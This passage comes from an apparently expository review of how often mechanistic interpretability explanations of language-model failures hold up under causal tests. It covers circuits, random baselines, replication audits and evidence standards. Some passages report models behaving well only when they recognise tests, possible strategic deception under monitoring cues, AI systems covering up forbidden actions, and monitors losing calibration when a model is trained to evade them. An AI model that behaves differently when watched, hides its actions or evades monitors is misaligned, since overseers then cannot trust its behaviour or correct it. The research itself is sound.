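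They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They argue that a logit difference can shrink by half without changing a single answer, and a patch that flips 4.2% of predictions looks to them like a failure to find anything. They add that in experiments on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which invites overfitting. Makelov and colleagues have a fair answer on the metric, since several components usually contribute to a circuit's output, and one that shifts the logit difference by half is significant even if it can't flip the prediction alone. The overfitting objection doesn't apply to the name task, where they tested on new names and sentence templates.

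Both sides conclude that this feedforward block does little or nothing to convey the order of the names. The counterexample shows that a weaker effect after removing the disconnected part isn't enough to discredit a direction. But it doesn't affect the comparison with the whole block, which matters more for explaining failures because a direction that changes an error when patched may have had no role in producing it.

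### More than one explanation fits

Components A and B from the table can also lead researchers to conflicting conclusions. A researcher who keeps only A and ablates everything else gets the full 4 logits, and so does one who keeps only B. Each circuit is 100% faithful and contains nothing superfluous, and each researcher may publish theirs as *the* mechanism.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often more than one explanation fits the same network. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In every kind of test they ran, more than one explanation passed. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with algorithms and looked for matches in the network, several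 algorithms could match the same network under intervention, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

Listing every candidate explanation is impossible in a large model, so nobody knows how many rivals a typical published circuit has. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't necessarily help, as A and B show. More interventions sometimes help. Recording what A and B each contribute in an intact run would show that B contributes nothing.

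### Explanations of random networks

Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis involved many comparisons and did not correct for their number.

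The equivalent for a language model is a network with random weights. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to detect positive and negative film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model, and from 100 copies with random weights. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained model, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives different words different vectors, so the average over a review still reflects which words it contains, including words like "dreadful" that indicate its sentiment.

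Other properties gave mixed results. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. For the coordinates of places, a probe on Pythia-160M's embeddings, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation. After random layers this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the model computes something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, such results mean only that much of the information was already in the input, not that the trained layers lack it.

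Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited in the same paper, found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Researchers often check a feature by having a language model describe it and scoring how well the description predicts when the feature activates. Joshi and colleagues note that these scores can also be high for random structure. The case for the persona features that researchers linked to emergent misalignment therefore rests on the steering experiments, and a plausible description of a feature adds little.

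Intervention-based methods can also mislead. In one popular approach, a researcher proposes an algorithm, fits a map between its variables and the network's activations, and checks that swapping activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that this can yield explanations for random networks in general, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Suppose the proposed algorithm first determines which name in a sentence is repeated and then picks the other one. A random network does neither, but its activations may still preserve the whole sentence. A flexible enough map can work out the repeated name by itself and select whichever activations lead to the required output. The explanation then gets an excellent score, although the map computed what the researcher attributes to the network. Allowing only simple maps, such as linear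 ones, limits this problem but may miss anything the network encodes in a more complicated way.

### A dispute over very small networks

Peer review can miss these problems even when the network is tiny and the task is fully understood. Lan and colleagues base their argument for continuous public review on the two contradictory studies of networks that learn mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The possible shuffles of five cards are an example, since one shuffle followed by another is always equivalent to a single shuffle. Researchers trained small networks to predict the results of such combinations, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

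Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that networks trained on group multiplication represent each group element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks instead track each element's membership in certain subsets called cosets. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) later showed that each account was partly right, and refined both to reconcile them.

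## What the available counts say about how often explanations survive

At least 24 causal claims about the failures discussed so far are specific enough to judge. The table gives the verdict on each, with the test that decided it or the test that is still needed.

| Failure | Named cause | Decisive or missing test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts missed mid-prompt | Attention weights favor the ends | Correcting the weights helped, but only small open models have been tested | Refined |
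| | Decay of attention inherent in RoPE | Barbero and colleagues showed that RoPE has no general decay | Refuted |
| | Mask and residual connections make it inevitable | The smallest Llama 2 has both but no U-shape | Refuted |
| | Place of useful text in the training data | Moving the text moved the bias, in small generators and retrievers | Refined |
| | Attention sinks | Nobody has compared mid-prompt accuracy with and without sinks | Unresolved |
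| Answers preferred by place or label | Label tokens such as "A" | Removing labels helped many 2023 models but not others | Refined |
| | Mask and positional encoding | Hiding the order removed the preference, but they don't set its direction | Refined |
| | A few late neurons in GPT-2 | No test question had A as its answer | Unresolved |
| Collapse in long streams | Loss of the sink tokens | Restoring them restored four model families | Confirmed |
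| Drift after repeating a word | Breakdown of the first-token sink | Nobody has separated this from other effects of odd input | Unresolved |
| Errors from low-precision storage | Attention sinks | Sinks can occur without the extreme values that cause the errors | Refined |
| Misspelled or misedited words | Tokenizer | Models trained on bytes did not fail | Confirmed |
| Miscounted letters | Tokenizer | Separating the letters barely helped direct answers on long strings | Refined |
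| | Late layers suppress the right count | Nobody has ablated them to see whether accuracy rises | Unresolved |
| Wrong letter positions | Tokenizer | Only correlations exist | Unresolved |
| Arithmetic errors | Digits grouped from the left, in long additions | Regrouping with commas removed most errors | Confirmed |
| | Tokenizer in general | Carries cause trouble in every number format | Refined |
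| | Reliance on heuristics | Ablation explained right answers but not wrong ones | Unresolved |
| Glitch tokens | Rarity in the training text | Tokens predicted from the weights failed too | Confirmed |
| Low probability of split strings | Lack of a token of their own | Probability jumps at the vocabulary cutoff | Confirmed |
| Wrong facts | Storage in particular layers | Tracing did not predict where edits work | Refined |
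| Toxic text | A few neurons that DPO quiets | They account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect | Refined |
| Broad misalignment | Persona features can control it | Steering raised and lowered it in several model families | Confirmed |
| | Narrow training strengthens a bad persona | Nobody has blocked the persona while keeping what the training taught | Unresolved |

Of the 24 claims, 6 were confirmed, 9 were refined, 2 were refuted and 7 remain unresolved. A quarter survived as originally stated, and 15, or 63%, survived at least in part.

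Only two of the 24 claims were refuted outright. Both were claims that a design feature makes the failure unavoidable, which a single counterexample can disprove. A weaker version of each is still open. Of the seven claims that the tokenizer or a token's rarity causes the failure, four held up, compared with two of the other 17. Claims about tokens may have done better partly because they are easier to test, often just by retyping a prompt or training a small model.

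### How far the number can move

With so few claims, chance alone could shift the result a good deal. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share. If a share p of n claims survived, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 6 of 24, this gives (0.330 ± 0.191) / 1.160, or 12% to 45%. The next table shows the same calculation for other ways of counting.

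| What counts as survival | Claims included | Survivors | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 24 | 6 | 25% | 12–45% |
| Confirmed or refined | All 24 | 15 | 63% | 43–79% |
| Confirmed | The 17 with a decision | 6 | 35% | 17–59% |
| Confirmed or refined | The 17 with a decision | 15 | 88% | 66–97% |

The choice of definition affects the survival rate more than chance does. Someone could truthfully report a rate of 25% or 88% from the same 24 verdicts. The higher figure leaves out the seven unresolved claims, which in effect assumes that they would do as well as the others. If all seven eventually failed, the strict rate would stay at 25% and the lenient rate would be 63%. If all seven were fully right, the rates would be 54% and 92%.

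The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides the claims. The tokenizer explanation appears three times for letters and twice for arithmetic, and the persona explanation appears twice. Merging each group into one broad claim would leave 20 claims, 3 of them confirmed, and lower the strict rate to 15%. The lenient rate would hardly change, at 65%.

Some verdicts are also debatable. A "confirmed" verdict requires researchers to have changed the named cause, but nobody did this for glitch tokens or split strings. A stricter judge would confirm only 4 of the 24 explanations, or 17%.

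The interval also assumes that the claims are independent, but the 24 claims concern only about 14 failures, and five of the claims are about one failure, involving the middle of the prompt. In the extreme case where claims about the same failure always have the same outcome, the interval around 25% would widen to about 10 to 51%.

### Which claims get tested

The claims counted here are not a random sample, although the calculations treat them as one. Researchers are more likely to test famous explanations, and those who spend months on one often have a reason to doubt it, which lowers the observed survival rate. Unpublished failures raise the rate, because a team that looks for a known mechanism in another model and doesn't find it may blame its own code and move on without reporting the result.

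When such null results do appear, they may be published outside journals. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* is a forum post that reports an attempt to repeat an experiment Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran on Claude models. Lindsey added the direction of a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. The replication tested many layers and strengths on Llama and found no case that met Lindsey's strict criterion. The post also cites a 2026 study in which other large open models could detect that something was odd without identifying the concept. Whether the finding survived therefore depends on whether it requires a model to identify the concept or only to detect that something is odd.

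The table includes almost no obscure claims. Outside researchers have probably never tested most of them, so the unresolved group would likely be much larger than 7 in 24 in a random sample of published explanations. The estimate that a quarter survive intact and about six in ten are at least partly right applies to explanations prominent enough for someone to follow up.

### Rerunning, repeating and testing the cause

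Independent counts of replications could help, but "replication" covers three activities. Rerunning a paper's code checks whether the procedure yields the reported numbers. Repeating a finding on new models checks whether it generalizes. Testing the causal claim means changing the named cause, or comparing it with a rival cause, and observing what happens to the failure. An explanation can name the wrong cause even if every rerun and repetition succeeds.

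The most detailed count of reruns comes from interpretability research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist, and applied it to 30 projects. Ten were AI agents' replications of published studies, ten were AI agents' explorations of open questions, and ten were the code repositories of human-written papers. At least one reproducibility check failed in 93% of the projects, at least one coherence check (such as whether the evidence supports the conclusion) in 80%, and at least one generalization check in 10%.

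The 93% failure rate is less alarming than it looks, because a project counted as failing if it failed any of the 11 reproducibility checks in any of MechEvalAgent's three runs. If each check independently had a 20% chance of failing, 91% of projects would fail at least one in a single run. Many of the failures were missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, which the AI agents had often fixed a few steps later. Checks on the quality of the code's execution failed 60% of the time, compared with 13% for checks on the replication, including whether its results and conclusions matched the original ones.

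The coherence failures are more worrying for anyone who relies on the conclusions. One agent studied the circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences with two names. It reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components.

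For some projects, MechEvalAgent checked only something broad, such as whether the early layers of another model play a similar role, and the human evaluators considered that insufficient. The 10% therefore does not mean that nine in ten findings generalize. Two thirds of the projects came from AI agents, so none of the three percentages is a failure rate for published explanations.

AI evaluators that agree with a famous paper may also just be recalling it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, but the model showed signs of having memorized at least one of the analyses and could infer others from superficial cues. A simpler version, which received a fixed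 set of results and ran no experiments of its own, did about as well.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because the published explanation may be the one that is wrong. Haklay and colleagues examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labeled a "previous-token head". On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### Findings repeated on new models

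Second Look Research, which ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety papers in the summer of 2026, has mostly repeated findings on newer models. Its post *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* puts the cost at up to $5,000 per paper once the code works. The obstacles it lists include incomplete code and settings that differ from those in the paper. Two of its published replications were positive. In one of them, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found that a result about monitoring the written reasoning of Google's Gemini models held across 11 models from six families.

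The other, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, bears more directly on mechanisms. Lindsey had asked Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word was more strongly present in the activations when the model was told to think about it. The replication found this gap in all 14 open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. It did not clearly reproduce Lindsey's further observation that the gap is larger in less capable models.

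The researchers who replicated the effect doubt that it involves anything like self-reflection, because even tiny models show it. They suspect that the instruction just marks the sentence's tokens as worth attending to, but they haven't tested this. The finding has survived very well so far, but its explanation is unresolved.

Two positive results are too few to estimate a rate, and a longer list from the same group would not be a random sample. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the group's founder plans to choose papers partly for their influence, partly because they seem unlikely to replicate, and partly by how much time and money the work would take. Choosing papers that seem unlikely to replicate pushes the success rate down, and choosing by time and money could exclude whole kinds of experiment, such as large retraining runs. The founder expected most replications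 to find that everything works apart from a few very minor issues, but warned that matching a paper's statistics doesn't prove that the effect is real.

One replication reproduced a finding but cast doubt on its explanation. A 2025 study by Koorndijk reported that a model complied with requests differently depending on cues about monitoring, which looked like strategic deception. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)* found an even larger difference, which on its own would have counted as a success for that explanation. But replacing the labels in the prompt with meaningless ones greatly reduced or removed the difference in most models, which suggests that they were reacting to familiar words. The evidence is limited, since 14 of 16 models almost never complied under any condition.

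### The missing audit

Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of how often mechanistic explanations survive causal tests. The closest work, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), reviews how ten well-known papers report their claims. None of the ten has a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a cause. None fully meets the review's standard for testing whether its claim could be false, though three meet it in part. Five treat a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two.

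Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. They extended the count to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. This adds little evidence about how common the problem is, because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section could hardly appear. An explanation can also be correct even if the paper doesn't state its assumptions.

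The online collection *Case Studies* comes closer to a count of survivors by grading the evidence for 13 mechanistic claims. Two received the top grade, but only as claims about toy models. The next grade went to the claim that pairs of attention heads continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. Seven were "causally suggestive", including the claim that feedforward blocks store facts, and three were only proposed. The share of fully supported claims is low, as in the strict count above, but most of these claims explain abilities rather than failures, and the grades are based on existing evidence, not new experiments.

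Other fields have much better counts. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Reviewers checked the plans in advance, and the samples were generally large enough that the replications were very unlikely to miss a real effect of the original size. The replications showed the original pattern with statistical significance for 151 claims, or 55%. This rate covers findings rather than their explanations, so it can't serve as a benchmark for the 25% or the 63%.

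A comparable audit of mechanistic explanations would have to select claims at random, before anyone knew whether they had held up. If the true strict rate is near 25%, about 70 independent claims would narrow the interval to roughly 10 percentage points either side. Human evaluators checking MechEvalAgent's work took an average of 2.2 hours per project, mostly to find out whether code ran and results generalized. Testing whether the proposed causes are correct would take far longer, especially when it requires training new models.

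## Evidence standards for causal claims in alignment

Only about a quarter of the best-known explanations have held up as first stated, so a developer can't base a safety decision on one just because it is published and plausible. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify three things before they call something a cause: the exact quantity they claim to know (the estimand), the changes to the model that they allow as tests, and the explanations that would still fit all the results. They illustrate the last point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, but they respond differently to a magnet. Explanations that the available tests can't tell apart form an equivalence class, and the evidence supports the whole class rather than any one member.

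### Pearl's ladder applied to toxic output

Pearl's ladder has three levels of question. Association is about whether two things vary together, and intervention is about what happens on average when somebody changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about a single case, such as whether this output would have been different if something inside the model had been different. Evidence from one level isn't enough to answer questions at a higher one. The table applies the levels to toxic text in GPT-2 Medium. The last row is invented, and the others use the experiments on DPO and toxic neurons.

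| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe recognizes toxic comments with 94% accuracy | A monitor could flag similar text | The model uses this information when it writes toxic text |
| Intervention | After DPO, making seven toxic neurons' key vectors ten times longer brings the toxicity back | Amplifying these neurons is enough to cause toxic text on the tested prompts | DPO works by quieting them |
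| Intervention | Setting 256 toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO gives 24% of DPO's effect | Quieting them accounts for about a quarter of the effect on these prompts | The share is similar in other models |
| Counterfactual | The model insults a user, and an investigator reruns the prompt with the neurons quieted and gets a civil reply | Quieting them would have prevented this insult | It would prevent other insults, or nothing else would have prevented this one |

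One intervention row estimates the effect of amplifying the neurons, and the other estimates the share of DPO's benefit that comes from quieting them. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of amplification, but their conclusion about how DPO works depends on that share. Rival explanations remain even after the better experiment. Yang and colleagues also matched DPO's effect with tiny changes to about half the neurons, so an intervention that lowers toxicity doesn't by itself show what DPO did.

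Joshi and colleagues hold that a researcher making a counterfactual claim must infer from the original run whatever hidden factors shaped it, change one thing, and recompute the output with those factors held fixed. In their view, ordinary patching does only the second step. This standard seems too strict for a simple question about activations, because an investigator can rerun the network on the same prompt with the same random draws. Questions about concepts are harder. To find out whether the model's replies would have stayed civil if it hadn't represented the user as an enemy, the investigator must know which activations represent "enemy" and which others would have changed along with them.

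Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how often papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human checking, compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as claiming something at a higher level than the method supports. For 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because researchers had only trained a probe but wrote that the model "encodes" a property.

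These percentages are rough. When seven language models classified the same claims under identical instructions, all seven agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of the claims, and their estimates of the share that goes too far ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording, not whether the findings are true. Even their own paper classifies "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in the rules for the pilot study and as association in the checklist for authors.

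### Six tests and what they cost

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what people will do with it. Six tests would have settled, or could still settle, many of the disputes about the explanations examined so far. The table groups these tests by the decision that depends on the claim, and each group adds to the ones above it.

| Decision | Test | A case it decides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
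| Relying on a warning signal | Write down a prediction before the experiment | Fact storage: tracing should have predicted where edits work, and didn't | Almost nothing extra |
| Using a fix in the conditions tested | Test necessity and sufficiency | Late layers suppressing letter counts: removing them should raise accuracy | At least two runs per component and prompt |
| | Compare with random components | An AI agent's proposed circuit: ablating it had 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts | A few dozen repeats |
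| Expecting a fix to hold elsewhere | Test a named rival | Bolmo's better spelling: extra exercises explained 74% of the gain on CUTE, and bytes the rest | One more training run |
| | Repeat in other model families | Toxic neurons: 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 2.5% in Gemma 2 | Modest for open models, prohibitive for outsiders with closed ones |
| | Retrain with one part changed, if the claim is about architecture | Mid-prompt failures: causal mask or training text | Several training runs, usually of small models |

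A prediction is only useful for testing an explanation if rival explanations don't imply it too. For example, position bias and the rival idea that concentrating attention helps everywhere both implied that calibrating attention would raise accuracy in the middle of the prompt. Accuracy mostly rose at the ends as well. If Hsieh and colleagues had also predicted that it would fall there, their results would have counted more clearly against position bias as the whole explanation.

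Testing necessity and sufficiency takes a lot of compute in large models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the compute needed for ablation and patching grows in proportion to the number of components. Ablating each attention head once on 100 prompts takes 14,400 runs in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, and 512,000 in Llama 3 70B, which has 5,120. Because one head can compensate for the loss of another, a careful researcher would also want to ablate them in pairs, of which there are about 10,000 in the small model and 13 million in the large one.

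Researchers often start with gradients, which estimate, in one pass, the effect of a small change to each component. They then ablate only the components that look important. This shortcut can miss a backup attention head that has no effect until another head fails.

Random baselines take little compute, but they are only fair if they resemble what is being tested. If a researcher ablates ten very active heads in the last layers and compares them with ten nearly inactive heads elsewhere, ablating the first group will probably do more damage, whatever its function. The random heads should come from the same layers as the tested heads and be about as active. In steering experiments, a random direction should be as long as the one being tested.

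Controlled retraining is more practical with small models. Gu and colleagues did most of their work on attention sinks with 60-million-parameter models, then confirmed the main result at one billion parameters. A small model may not fail in the same way as a large one, so a claim about deployed models also needs an intervention on at least one deployed model.

No explanation examined so far has clearly passed all six tests. The explanation of why streaming models collapse probably comes closest. Researchers tested it with interventions in four model families, ruled out a rival explanation and ran controlled retraining experiments.

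### Continuous review and the limits of checklists

Even a well-tested claim can lose its support later, and readers of the original paper may never hear about it. Lan and colleagues propose supplementing peer review with a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms, negative results and unfinished experiments, and can revise them at any time. Much of this material now sits in forum threads and chat servers, where newcomers rarely find it. Users would also debate guidelines and back them with experiments. Models for this include GRADE, a framework for rating clinical evidence, and MIAME, a set of reporting rules for gene-activity experiments. To encourage this unglamorous work, the platform would give each contributor a public record of their reviews and contributions, much as GitHub does for programmers.

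The most useful part of the proposal may be its method of tracing claims to their sources. Each claim would link to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on, and if one of these failed, everyone following the claim would get a warning. Such warnings could have kept later papers from repeating the rebutted idea that RoPE inherently makes attention decay with distance. AI agents would rerun code and do much of the tracing, and people would check their work.

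Lan and colleagues also suggest software that uses weighted logical rules to estimate how likely each claim is to be valid. This is less convincing because the estimates depend on how strongly each piece of evidence supports each claim, and there is little data for setting those weights. Readers might also mistake a score such as 0.83 for a measurement. Lan and colleagues leave the final judgment to people and acknowledge that the platform depends on active users it doesn't yet have.

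They also warn that a study can pass a checklist and gain a false appearance of rigor. An important component can also fail a test of necessity because a backup takes over its function. The six tests are therefore better used as questions than as pass-or-fail criteria. If an explanation fails one, its author should say why and run another experiment to check that reason.

Another objection is that fixed standards discourage new methods, especially in a young field that hasn't agreed on good practice. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal, and that the community should drop any that nobody can justify. Such leniency is reasonable for exploratory research, where a mistaken explanation does little harm, but less so when a company cites an explanation as grounds for releasing a model.

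### Can a tool be useful without a true explanation?

Some researchers think the demand for true explanations is a mistake. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen so that success on them would be evidence of progress toward a safety goal. It also starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail, an approach the team calls "method minimalism".

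Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. During an audit, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of how the model recognizes tests to show that the 0% rate was falsely reassuring.

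The example supports the pragmatic view, but it depends on a causal claim. The 8% is evidence about the model's ordinary behavior only if the steering suppressed the model's recognition of tests and didn't itself cause misbehavior. One way to check is to compare the results with those from steering with random vectors of the same length. A tool may be useful without a full explanation of how it works, but researchers still have to establish what it does.

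The DeepMind team's experience also shows the value of predicting results in advance. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and for a long time measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from predicting that probes built on sparse autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better, a prediction that was mostly wrong.

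Joshi and colleagues use the same failure to argue against relying on proxies alone. Success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the tool would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. A probe that works on one set of prompts may have learned to detect harmful intent, or only the phrases that accompany it in those prompts. The two groups disagree partly about timing, since Nanda and colleagues want to find out quickly whether a method is any good, while Joshi and colleagues want to know beforehand where it will stop working.

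Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that language models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following single molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out most of what they do. It will tend to leave out rare cases, where many of the risks are.

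Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that mechanistic explanations have a poor track record. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies and controls patterns of activity across many neurons.

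Their argument is strong against explaining an entire model, but much weaker against explaining one failure. For example, GPT-3.5's errors in long additions can be explained in a paragraph, and adding commas to the numbers removes most of them. The claim that no interpretability finding has held up over time is also too strong, since some of the explanations examined so far have been confirmed. Williams and colleagues add that mechanisms exist at many levels, as they do in biology, so an explanation based on broad activity patterns can be just as mechanistic as one about single neurons. But a claim that a direction controls honesty still needs the same comparisons with random controls and tests on new prompts as a claim about a neuron.

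A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction in a way that may also seem to favor usefulness. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that only read text may miss more. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

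Monitoring activations requires reliable prediction, but investigating an incident requires counterfactual evidence about what would have stopped the model from acting as it did. Anthropic's team has therefore become more practical without giving up causal explanation. It has mainly narrowed its question from how the whole model works to why the model did one particular thing.

### When prediction is enough

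A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows why its signal accompanies bad behavior. Suppose a model takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a probe flags 90 of the harmful actions along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 10,089 alarms, fewer than 1% of them real. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many alarms they can check and how much damage the ten missed actions could do, not on what causes the signal.

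The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same, so the developer has to keep measuring them on fresh examples and start again after changing the model. Training can change how a signal relates to the behavior it predicts, particularly if the training rewards the model for not setting off the monitor. For example, a monitor calibrated on GPT-2 Medium's toxic neurons before DPO might give misleading readings afterward.

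A developer who claims that a fix will work in untested conditions needs to know what caused the failure. For example, steering the web agent that invented page elements worked much less well when the format of the action list changed. Without knowing what the steering acted on, nobody could have predicted the drop. The explanation of GPT-3.5's addition errors does allow such predictions. If misaligned digit groups cause the errors, commas should be unnecessary in a model whose tokenizer already groups digits from the right.

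If testing in the new conditions is easy and safe, a developer can skip the explanation and run the test, which is often sensible for ordinary software. This doesn't work when a failure would be too harmful to risk even once, or when the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% came from tests of the very behavior Anthropic wanted to rule out, and more tests of the same kind would have given the same false reassurance.
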